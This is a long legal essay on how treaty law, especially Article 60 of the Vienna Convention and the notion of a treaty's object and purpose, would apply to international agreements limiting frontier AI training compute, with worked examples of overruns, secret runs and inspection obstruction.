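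The two approaches may also differ less in court than on paper. In the Colozza case, the European Court of Human Rights decided that Italy had to achieve a result, a fair hearing for a man convicted in his absence, but still asked what more Italy could have done. A sensible treaty would treat the run itself as a breach and consider the government's diligence when determining the consequences. A careful government would have to end the violation and repair the damage, but the other parties would not be released from their obligations.

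### How Article 60 works

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets out when one party's breach allows the others to terminate or suspend a treaty. China has been a party to the Convention since 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, so Article 60 binds the United States only to the extent that it reflects customary international law. The US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that agreements outside the Convention remain subject to the rules that bind states independently of it.

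Most of Article 60 probably reflects custom. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that the Convention's rules on termination for breach codified existing custom "in many respects". South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate and refused to leave after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate. The Court found that the Assembly had properly ended it after South Africa's deliberate and persistent violations destroyed the mandate's object and purpose. It also held that a right to terminate for breach exists even if a treaty doesn't mention one.

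The phrase "in many respects" leaves some doubt about the details. States broadly accept the definition of material breach and an injured party's right to respond to one. The more detailed rules for multilateral treaties have been tested much less, and the Convention's dispute procedures are only partly customary law. American practice supports the core of the rule. In 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, on the ground that Russia was in material breach.

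Paragraph 3 defines two kinds of material breach. One is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention doesn't allow, for instance if a government declares that the compute limit no longer binds it and opens its data centres to unlimited training. The International Law Commission notes that a state can repudiate a treaty before it is due to perform, so the other parties wouldn't have to wait for the first training run over the limit. The other kind is a breach of any provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. A compute treaty's central limit would almost certainly qualify, but whether its other provisions do depends on how one interprets the treaty's object and purpose.

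Paragraph 1 covers bilateral treaties. If China materially breached an agreement with the United States, the United States could terminate the agreement or suspend all or part of it. The agreement would not end automatically, so the United States could instead keep the limits in force while it tried to bring China back into compliance.

Paragraph 2 offers three routes in a multilateral treaty. Under the first, the other parties can terminate or suspend the treaty, either with the offender or altogether, but only by unanimous agreement. In a treaty with forty parties, a single ally of the offender could block this. Under the second, a party specially affected by the breach can act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This is of little use with a compute limit, because a state that trains a model above the limit would still breach its obligation to every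 other party.

The third route, which matters most, lets any innocent party suspend its own obligations if the agreement is "of such a character" that one party's material breach radically changes the position of all of them. The drafters had disarmament agreements in mind, since a country that continues to disarm while another rearms may be in danger, whomever the rearmament is aimed at. A ban on frontier training seems to fit if its parties fear that a lead in AI would be decisive. An agreement that only required states to declare large runs fits less well. If one party concealed a run, the others would lose a warning, but they could keep declaring their own runs at no greater risk than before.

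It is unclear how the third route applies to a breach by a small country. The test in the text is the character of the treaty, which suggests that a breach by Luxembourg would let every other party suspend the treaty, just as a breach by China would. A court might instead ask whether the particular breach had changed anything. The answer matters because, under Article 60, suspension is the most a single party can achieve in a multilateral treaty without the others.

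Under Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any provision in the treaty about breaches takes priority over the general rules. The parties could list the violations that justify suspension, require a vote first, or rule out suspension. The MIRI draft gives its Executive Council a range of responses, and a court would have to decide whether these replace or supplement the general rules. A careful draft would settle this expressly.

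**Humanitarian treaties.** Paragraph 5 prevents states from using a breach to set aside provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, such as bans on reprisals against prisoners. The exception is meant for people whom a state might mistreat in revenge. It would be strange if it forced every party to keep to a compute limit that its rival had abandoned, though someone could argue that an agreement to prevent human extinction is as humanitarian as any treaty.

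Under Article 65, a state that wants to terminate or suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. In three months, 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Any state that feared a rival gaining a decisive lead would surely claim special urgency. A state could also raise the breach as a defence if accused of failing to comply, even if it had not given notice earlier.

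### Acting before the breach

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute, known as Variant C, that would divert the river on Czechoslovak territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, partly because of this construction. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube that October.

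The International Court of Justice decided in 1997 that Hungary had tried to terminate the treaty too early. Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the river, not during construction, when it could still have abandoned the project. Hungary had also given just six days' notice, and its own earlier violations had prejudiced its right to terminate. The Court added that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify termination under this rule. Violations of other treaties or of general international law may justify countermeasures, but not termination.

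Hungary's breach entitled Czechoslovakia to respond, but the Court found that diverting the river was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Although both countries had broken the treaty, the Court held that it remained in force.

Like Variant C, a data centre may take a year to build and very little time to misuse. With 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, a developer would reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. If the treaty limits only training, the other parties have no right to suspend it during construction. They gain that right only when the forbidden run takes place, and by the time they can act, the run is probably over. This is a strong reason to make the preparations a breach as well. The MIRI draft does this by forbidding undeclared clusters, although it allows declared clusters to grow to any size.

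### The 1% overrun

Suppose a software error causes a developer to stop a run on 10,000 H100s 34 minutes late, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit is 10^24. The treaty imposes an absolute duty, so the state is in breach. The limit is plainly essential to the treaty's purpose and the treaty has only two parties, so on a literal reading of Article 60, the other party may terminate the whole agreement.

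In the definition of material breach, "essential" describes the provision and not the violation, so a tiny violation of an essential provision counts and a gross violation of a minor one doesn't. One defense of this bright line is that if small excesses never counted, a state could exceed a limit by 1%, then 5%, then 20%, and argue each time that nothing serious had happened. The injured party is also free to overlook a trivial breach or suspend only part of the treaty.

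But the literal reading fits badly with the word "material" and with the drafters' intent. In their 1966 commentary, the drafters agreed unanimously that only serious breaches should justify termination. They preferred "material" to "fundamental" in order to cover important supporting provisions, such as those on inspection, as well as central ones. The American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement of US foreign relations law, an influential unofficial summary, requires a "significant" violation of an essential provision. Other scholars reject this addition because the states that adopted the Convention did not include it in the text.

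The cases don't resolve the dispute. South Africa's violations in Namibia were grave on any reading. The closest case to the 1% overrun is the Interim Accord judgment of 2011. In the 1995 accord, Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour, then provisionally called the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under that name. Greece objected to its admission to NATO in 2008 and tried to justify this by alleging breaches by its neighbour. The Court found only one: an army unit had displayed a prohibited symbol, a practice that ended in 2004. It held that this was not a material breach, and that Greece had in any case not shown that its objection was a response to it.

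The Court did not say whether the incident fell short of a material breach because the rule on symbols was not essential or because the violation was trivial. The symbol had been one of the main sources of the quarrel the accord was meant to calm, so the triviality of the violation may well have mattered. Anyone defending an accidental overrun would cite this case, but it is weak authority.

A court would probably avoid ending a major arms control agreement over 34 minutes of computation, for instance by relying on the duty to perform treaties in good faith. However, the United States and China may never agree to let a court decide. The literal reading would then be most useful to a country that had gained a lead and wanted an excuse to leave. It could usually find one, because two accepted ways of estimating the compute used in the same run differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, far more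 than 1%. The parties would do better to specify in the treaty how large an excess must be to count as a material breach.

### Termination, suspension, countermeasures and withdrawal

A state that believes another has cheated has several lawful responses, and only some of them depend on a material breach.

| Response | Effect on the treaty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for breach | Ends the parties' future obligations | A material breach |
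| Suspension for breach | Pauses obligations, which can later resume | A material breach |
| Countermeasure | None: the injured state temporarily withholds something it owes | A breach of any gravity |
| Withdrawal | Ends it for the departing state | A right to withdraw, but no breach |
| Retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act) | None | Nothing |

After termination, a state can train any model it likes, but during a suspension Article 72 requires the parties to refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Training a frontier model during a suspension could be such an act, because the state would return to the treaty with a capability that the limit was meant to prevent. The state could promise to delete the model, but the other parties would have trouble confirming that it had destroyed every copy, and its engineers would still remember what they had learned.

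An injured state can respond to lesser breaches with countermeasures. The International Law Commission describes these as a way to induce the offending state to stop and make reparation, not as punishment. They must be temporary, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It doesn't have to respond in kind, although a response in kind is more likely to be proportionate. If one country keeps inspectors out of a data centre, the other could close a similar site to inspectors until the first country readmits them. A forbidden training run would be much harder to justify as a countermeasure, because it can't easily be reversed.

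Under the 2001 articles, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it misreads a power record and stops meeting an obligation in response to a violation that never happened, it commits a breach itself, even if the mistake was honest.

The articles also exclude the use of force from countermeasures. The MIRI draft would allow cyber and military attacks as "Protective Actions". Not all of these could qualify as countermeasures, and the military ones would need another legal basis, such as self-defence or a UN Security Council decision. Retorsion is legally much simpler. Unless another agreement forbids it, a state can refuse to sell chips to a country it merely suspects of a violation, or refuse visas to that country's citizens.

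A party can withdraw from a treaty without proving a breach. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows it only where the parties intended such a right or the nature of the treaty implies one, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Many arms control treaties let a party leave, without accusing another party of a breach, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice.

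Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a similar clause for a compute treaty, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. It would still give the remaining parties more warning than Article 65 guarantees in an urgent case of breach.

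Finke thinks the same scenario might also allow a state to leave under Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. That seems doubtful, because the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. If negotiators had discussed how to handle a rival outside the treaty, the parties could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen one.

A withdrawal clause makes material breach less important in practice, because a government can give notice and leave even if it can't publish its intelligence or its evidence wouldn't convince anyone else. In 2019 the United States suspended its obligations to Russia under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for material breach and, at the same time, gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Material breach matters most to a state that can't wait out the notice period, or that wants to keep the treaty in force and return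 to it later.

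## The object and purpose of a compute agreement

Suppose a state trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and tells nobody. The run is half the size at which the MIRI draft bans training outright, but the state had a duty to report it. Under Article 60, this breach is material only if the duty to report is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. To decide that, lawyers need to know why the parties limited compute, and the existing proposals give different reasons.

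### What the phrase does in treaty law

A treaty's object and purpose matter well before anyone alleges a breach. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter gives the treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. The object and purpose can settle an ambiguity, such as whether additions of one-bit values count as floating-point operations. If the parties wanted to prevent dangerous models, an interpreter has a good reason to count these additions.

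A reservation lets a joining state exclude a treaty provision or change how it applies to that state. Article 19 requires reservations to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a country joined a compute treaty but exempted its military data centres, the other parties would normally have twelve months to object under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), and those that stayed silent would count as having accepted. An ally's acceptance would probably not make such a broad exemption valid. The Commission reasoned that such an acceptance would amount to a private amendment between the two states, and Article 41 rules out such amendments if they are incompatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

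Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force, unless the state has made clear that it won't join. If six months pass between signature and entry into force, a developer with 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP before the limits apply, and the MIRI draft would let the state keep the resulting model. Such a run could make a ban on dangerous models pointless, though it would do little damage to an agreement on early warning.

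### How lawyers identify a treaty's purpose

The test for reservations comes from the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 28 May 1951*. The Soviet Union and other states had signed the Genocide Convention with reservations, and some states had objected. The UN General Assembly asked whether a state could be a party while maintaining a reservation that others had objected to. The Court answered, by seven votes to five, that it could if the reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

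The Court identified that purpose by examining the Convention's origins and character, the aims of the General Assembly and the parties, and how the provisions related to each other and to those aims. It concluded that the Convention was purely humanitarian and that its parties had only a common interest in it, with no individual interests of their own. It also found that the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join, so a minor reservation should not keep a state out.

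The same method would give a less clear result for a compute agreement. In its preamble, MIRI warns of "the deaths of all people", which suggests a common interest like the one the Court identified in 1951. But the United States and China would each give up a possible lead over the other, and both would care about the balance of advantage, which the Court thought irrelevant to the Genocide Convention.

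The Court left each state to judge reservations "individually and from its own standpoint". It admitted that states might then reach different answers, and that an article on reservations could have avoided this. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* also notes that drafters are free to limit reservations in the text.

The Commission's guide, which is not a draft convention, took nearly 18 years and 16 reports, as its special rapporteur recalls in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. Under the guide, a reservation is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. According to the guide, readers should look for the object and purpose in the text, especially the title and preamble. They can also use the drafting history, the circumstances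 in which states concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, the parties' later practice.

A treaty's structure also matters when judging reservations. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) discusses reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. It starts from the article's place in the Convention and its role in achieving the overall purpose. In 2006 the Court accepted Rwanda's reservation to Article IX because the reservation did not affect the duties concerning genocide itself. A state that wanted to opt out of inspections under a compute treaty might cite that ruling. That argument would be hard to make under the MIRI draft, whose preamble recognises that the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

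Many lawyers doubt that these methods lead to one answer. Isabelle Buffard and Karl Zemanek asked in the title of a 1998 article whether object and purpose was "an enigma", and the International Law Commission cited them when it tried to define the phrase. Its rapporteur thought a definition was indispensable. The Commission reported that Russia agreed a definition would be useful but said the notion was hard to define. In 2005 one member of the Commission proposed treating the object as the treaty's essential content and the purpose as the goal behind it. The object of a compute treaty would then be the limit on training, and the purpose would be what that limit is meant to achieve.

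The purpose of a compute treaty is hard to identify partly because it can be described at different levels of abstraction. A lawyer could say that the same treaty aims to limit large training runs, prevent superintelligence or keep humanity alive. The first description adds almost nothing to the treaty's articles, and the last is broad enough to justify nearly any accusation. An opinion in IHRDA's database of African human rights cases suggests that the purpose of a treaty on a single subject, such as genocide or torture, is easy to decipher. A compute treaty also has a single subject, but its purpose is less obvious than that of a torture ban because people want to limit compute for several reasons.

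### Three reasons to limit compute

Buffard and Zemanek recommend forming a provisional view of a treaty's object and purpose from its title, preamble and any programmatic articles, and then testing that view against the rest of the text. The MIRI draft's title refers to preventing "the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence", its preamble repeats the aim, and Article I is headed "Primary Purpose". The rules on chips, research and inspections are all consistent with this aim. The preamble also includes the aim of preserving access to the benefits of AI, which an accused state could cite if its project was plainly harmless.

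In the agreement that Daley imagines in War on the Rocks, the parties keep developing AI and want to avoid being surprised. Early warning spares each of them an emergency mobilisation against a programme it has only just discovered. The parties can share this purpose without any of them believing that advanced AI is dangerous in itself.

A third reason is to gain time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. He proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. States could adopt the same aim in a treaty. Lifland argues that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump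 in capability once large runs resumed. A rule on research compute might therefore matter more to a pacing treaty than the limit on any single run.

The parties might never agree on a single purpose. Finke notes that states can share the goal of limiting AI development while disagreeing about the reason, which could be rogue AI, the failure of military deterrence, engineered pandemics or unemployment. An exit clause may be better evidence of the purpose than the preamble. The purpose is presumably safety if the limits last until researchers have shown that they can control advanced AI, but is more naturally read as delay if the limits expire after five years whatever happens. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty, so lawyers will rarely have seen this kind of evidence.

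### The same act under each purpose

The table compares the secret run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP with a declared run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that parties must declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and that the two treaties with a ban prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Purpose | Secret run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Declared run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing superintelligence | Arguable, but grave if it hid a new technique | Grave |
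| Early warning, no ban | Grave | Lawful if monitored |
| Slowing development | Slight, unless it is one of many | Depends on the time gained |

The secret run probably didn't produce a dangerous model if it used known methods, so whether it undermined the goal of prevention depends on what the inspectors missed. Under the MIRI draft, they would have checked the training code against the list of approved techniques. They missed very little if the state was hiding an ordinary translation model, but a much better algorithm may have removed the safety margin on which the ban depends. The other parties won't know which one the state hid until they see the code.

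If an agreement is meant to provide early warning, concealing a training run is itself the harm. It can be a material breach even if the model is useless, because the other parties can no longer assume that a party that hid one run has reported the others.

One run of this size matters little to a pacing treaty, because frontier models have used more than 10^25 FLOP since 2023 and the run would hardly change when anyone reaches the next level of capability. But researchers improve algorithms through many small experiments. A hundred secret runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be a substantial research programme, and the kind of hidden progress that worries Lifland.

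If a treaty's text doesn't make its purpose clear, each government can choose the purpose that suits its case. The accuser will say that the treaty was about trust and warning, and the accused will reply that it was about superintelligence and that nobody came close to building it. Both may be sincere if they signed for different reasons.

### How far compute and capability can diverge

An agreement meant to prevent an outcome also has the opposite problem, which is that a training run can stay within every limit and still produce what the parties feared. Better algorithms make this possible, and estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely.

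In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The threefold yearly fall in the MIRI report comes from this estimate. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the improvement had reached about fourfold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found much less progress for small models, under a hundredfold in eleven years. They attribute most of the larger gains to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

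The next table converts these figures into the time until a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP could match Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released in July 2024.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years after July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at most 1.5-fold | about 9 or more |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 6.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 3.5 |
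| Amodei | 4-fold | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 2.2 |

This has already happened on the fastest estimate, and won't happen until well into the 2030s on the slowest. Individual models can also be far off the trend. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, and MIRI estimates that V3 used about a thirteenth of the compute. Two models are weak evidence, since developers differ in efficiency at any given moment, but a treaty limit has to hold against the most efficient developer, not the average one.

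The average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. They worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend because jumps might come with little warning. All these figures come from a period when researchers had ever larger clusters for experiments. A treaty would probably slow the search for more efficient algorithms, though nobody knows by how much.

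### Whether a lawful run can breach the treaty

Take a simple treaty whose preamble commits the parties to prevent superintelligence and whose only limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A government laboratory finds a better algorithm and, with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, trains a model that would have required 10^26 when the parties signed. The case that this is a breach goes as follows:

1. The parties adopted the limit to stop anyone from building models above a certain level of capability.
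2. The number of FLOP merely stands in for that capability.
3. The new model is above that level, so the run damages the purpose as much as a forbidden run would.
4. A party must not defeat the object and purpose of a treaty in force, even by an act that no article forbids.
5. Therefore, the state has breached the treaty.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to defend because the drafters openly treat compute as a proxy for capability. Proving premise 3 requires evidence about the model, which the other parties may struggle to get. The legal dispute is mostly about premise 4.

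The International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment is the best support for the idea that a state can violate a treaty by defeating its object and purpose. The United States and Nicaragua had concluded a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. The Court held that American attacks on Nicaraguan territory and the 1985 trade embargo were calculated to deprive the treaty of its object and purpose, and it treated this as a separate wrong from breaching a particular article.

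But the judgment is a narrow precedent. The Court did not think that a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota went far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, which it defined as friendship in the specific fields the treaty covered, not friendship in general. By analogy, the purpose of the simple treaty may be to prevent superintelligence by limiting large training runs, so the laboratory's run, which wasn't large, might not defeat it. Judge Oda dissented, partly because the Vienna Convention imposes a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose only before the treaty enters into force. In the 1996 Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States, the Court read an article on "firm and enduring peace" as an objective that guides the interpretation of other articles, but that could not by itself give the Court jurisdiction over Iran's claims.

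The main objection to premise 4 is that a purpose can't create an obligation that the text lacks. A purpose helps an interpreter choose between possible meanings, but "more than 10^24" has no meaning that includes 9 × 10^23. States accept numerical limits partly because they want to know in advance what is lawful. The negotiators also knew that algorithms improve. Miotti's draft provides for regular review of its thresholds, which suggests that the parties should respond to a better algorithm by lowering the limit.

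Even if premise 4 is right, the other parties may gain little from it. Unless a state repudiates the treaty, a material breach requires the violation of a provision, and here the accuser can't name one. The other parties could still demand that the accused state stop, or take countermeasures, but they would have a weak basis for suspending the treaty.

In the simple case, the objection seems correct. The argument is stronger against a government that blocks every proposal to lower the limit while its own laboratory secretly develops the algorithm. That government seems to be breaching its separate obligation to perform the treaty in good faith.

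### Activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence

Article I of the MIRI draft tries to supply the missing provision. It bars each party from carrying out or allowing activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The article's stated reason is that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce ASI. The draft's commentary adds that the agreement must be strong enough to stop someone from building it by accident.

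It is not entirely clear that this clause is binding. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses "shall not", the usual treaty language for an obligation, but the version in the paper uses "does not", even though other articles in that draft use "shall". A government could argue that Article I only describes the parties' aims. However, the first paragraph of Article I ends by requiring each party to carry out "all other obligations" in the agreement, and the word "other" makes little sense unless the preceding sentences also contain obligations.

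The phrase "as described in this Agreement" is harder to interpret. If it restricts the clause to activities that later articles describe, Article I adds almost nothing to them. If it only points to those articles for further detail, the clause could cover any work that brings superintelligence closer, perhaps including a new chip design or a mathematics paper. Article II supports the restrictive reading, because it states that Articles IV to IX make the "full scope" of dangerous AI activities concrete, though the parties may extend the list.

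Even on the restrictive reading, the draft can still address the laboratory's 9 × 10^23 FLOP run, because any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only approved techniques. Using a new algorithm would violate that rule regardless of the model's capabilities. The accuser would not need to invoke the general clause or argue from the agreement's purpose.

The gap reappears below 10^22 FLOP, where parties may train models without oversight. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a run of that size would match a current run of 10^24 FLOP after about four years. The draft's restrictions on research might cover the discovery of the algorithm, but if the laboratory had copied it from abroad, the accuser would have to rely on the phrase "materially advance". The accused state would answer that Article IV expressly permits such runs, and specific permissions usually prevail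 over general prohibitions. It would probably win, unless the technical body had already lowered the threshold.

### Presuming an aim

The draft's second answer is to presume that certain development aims at superintelligence. Article II applies this presumption to development that the technical body has not authorised and that is "in violation of the limits described in Article IV". Both conditions must hold, so the presumption doesn't apply to a run that stays within the limits, however capable the model.

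The secret run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is a borderline case. The technical body did not authorise it, but Article IV refers to thresholds, and "limits" could mean only the bans or also the level at which a state must report. On the wider reading, failing to report a run would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The narrower reading is more sensible, especially as the agreement permits military responses.

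Where the presumption applies, it largely settles whether a breach concerns an essential provision. Under it, a run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP counts as development aimed at superintelligence, which Article I forbids under the heading "Primary Purpose". Everyone involved might still know that the presumption was false, since DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute and was not superintelligent.

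The presumption may also unintentionally tighten governments' duties. Article IV forbids a party to "permit" runs above the limit, and permitting a run arguably requires some knowledge of it. Article I requires a party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. If a company secretly exceeds the limit, the presumption treats its run as development that the state had to prevent, so a careful government could breach Article I even while complying with Article IV.

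A presumption that the accused can rebut would avoid most of this. Singapore, for instance, presumes that a person with more than two grams of pure heroin intends to traffic it, but the accused may prove otherwise. The MIRI draft allows no such rebuttal. If it did, a state could open its code and records to show that a software error had caused the overrun. The overrun would still breach Article IV, and the state, which has the best access to the evidence, would have to explain it.

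## Writing essential provisions in advance

Governments that disagree about why they limited compute will also disagree about which violations are grave. They can settle much of this during negotiations, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention gives a treaty's own clauses on breach priority over the general rules. Negotiators would have to list the ways a state could break the agreement, decide which violations should release the other parties from their obligations, and find wording that all parties will still read the same way years later.

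### Eight obligations and how states would break them

| Obligation | Typical violation | Could the agreement work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training within the limit | A state laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Declare AI chips | A ministry keeps 2,000 H100s in an unlisted warehouse | No |
| Declare accurately and on time | A register omits a new building, or arrives late | Not if states can lie, but it can survive delays |
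| Admit inspectors | Guards turn a team away for a week | No |
| Leave monitoring devices alone | Staff feed old footage to a camera | No |
| Not hide from satellites | Builders disguise a cooling plant | Probably |
| Protect whistleblowers | Police arrest an engineer who reported a run | Yes, but less well |
| Stop private runs | An official learns of a company's run and lets it finish | No |

The limit on training compute is easy to identify as essential, because the other obligations exist to protect it. In an agreement that only requires declarations, the essential provision is the duty to declare large training runs.

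The agreement needs a duty to declare chips because 2,000 undeclared H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, and monitors at the declared sites would see none of it. Many violations of this duty would still be trivial. Undeclared chips do no harm while they are switched off, and a university with 17 H100s, one more than the MIRI draft allows without a declaration, would need almost four years to break the training ban.

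Late declarations can matter more than they seem to. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require each state to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days. In 90 days, 1,000 unregistered H100s could perform 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft narrows this gap by requiring 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips. A ministry that files a week late does little damage if inspectors are already monitoring the chips. A treaty should treat knowingly leaving a building off the register far more severely than such a delay, because the omission defeats the system.

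Declarations are of little use if nobody can check them. If a site with 10,000 H100s refused inspectors for a week, it could do 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training in that time, and the delay would give its staff time to erase records. Tampering with a camera or power meter has the same effect and is easier to condemn, because nobody has a lawful reason to do it. But tampering is hard to prove, since cameras and meters also fail on their own.

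The agreement would probably work without a ban on hiding from satellites. The MIRI draft forbids "deliberate concealment measures", a phrase also used in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But intelligence agencies will search for secret sites regardless of the treaty, and a state that hides a large cluster is already violating its duty to declare it. The ban is mainly useful when satellites can show that a state is hiding something but not what it is hiding.

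Nuclear arms control has worked for decades without protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or in the inspection agreements under it, protects informants from their own government. Compute limits depend more on insiders, because a few hundred chips are hard to detect by satellite. One arrest can deter many engineers from reporting violations, so retaliation deserves a strong response, but releasing every party from the training limit would not help the imprisoned whistleblower.

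Companies train most frontier models, so a treaty that let governments ignore private runs would not cover most of the training it is meant to limit. A government's duty to stop prohibited private runs is therefore essential, at least once it knows about them.

### Why obstruction can be as grave as an illegal run

If an illegal training run releases the other parties from their obligations but refusing inspectors brings only a reprimand, a state that has trained an illegal model will refuse inspectors. The penalty for illegal training would then apply only to states that were unwilling or unable to obstruct inspections.

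Obstruction also does harm by hiding how much compute was used. Inspectors can measure the excess from a known overrun and test the model, but if they are denied access to 10,000 H100s for a week, the other parties know only that the total lies between zero and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cautious governments will plan for the higher figure.

The argument against treating obstruction as a grave breach is that states obstruct for many reasons. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that a monitor who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which sites support national security work. If any refusal counted as a grave breach, a hostile government could demand access to the most sensitive military data centre it knew of and use the refusal as an excuse to leave the treaty.

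The case of Iraq shows that obstructing inspectors does not prove a state is hiding weapons. Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors led to a bombing campaign in December 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their Protective Actions. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

A treaty can treat obstruction as serious without claiming that it proves an illegal run, for example by judging it by how much computation it could have hidden. At 50% utilisation, 100 H100s left unmonitored for a day could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, while 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in six hours. This test doesn't depend on motive, and it avoids punishing a state for a brief dispute at a small site.

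### Drafting techniques and what they cost

The easiest technique is to name the essential articles, such as those on the training limit, declared sites and monitoring. This makes clear that inspection matters as much as the limit. But on a literal reading of Article 60, exceeding the limit by even 1% would then justify ending the treaty. An accused state would also argue that any article missing from the list can't be essential.

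Listing acts instead of articles solves the problem of trivial violations, because a list can include "more than 1,000 undeclared H100s" and leave out a university that fails to declare 17. However, negotiators have to foresee what states will do, and each government will try to keep off the list whatever it expects to be caught doing.

A tolerance sets a second threshold above the limit, and only overruns beyond that threshold count as serious. The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable understanding about slight breaches of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. For compute, a tolerance of 10% would often be smaller than the measurement error, because the two ways of estimating a run's compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A tolerance of 50% is more realistic, but developers might start aiming for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the limit but within the tolerance. The treaty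 can discourage this by keeping every overrun unlawful, while letting other parties suspend the treaty only over those that exceed the tolerance.

Presumptions help when the accused state holds the evidence. The MIRI draft presumes a forbidden aim, but a presumption about facts would be more useful. Compute that a state hasn't accounted for would count as training unless the state showed what else the chips did. An innocent state with poor records couldn't rebut this presumption, and one with good records might have to reveal military work to clear itself.

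A duty to report and halt an accidental overrun works only if states fare better by reporting it than by hiding it, so the treaty has to promise milder treatment to states that report. A government could abuse this promise by conducting a secret run and reporting it as an accident only when inspectors start asking about it. The milder treatment should therefore apply only to overruns reported before the technical body inquires about them.

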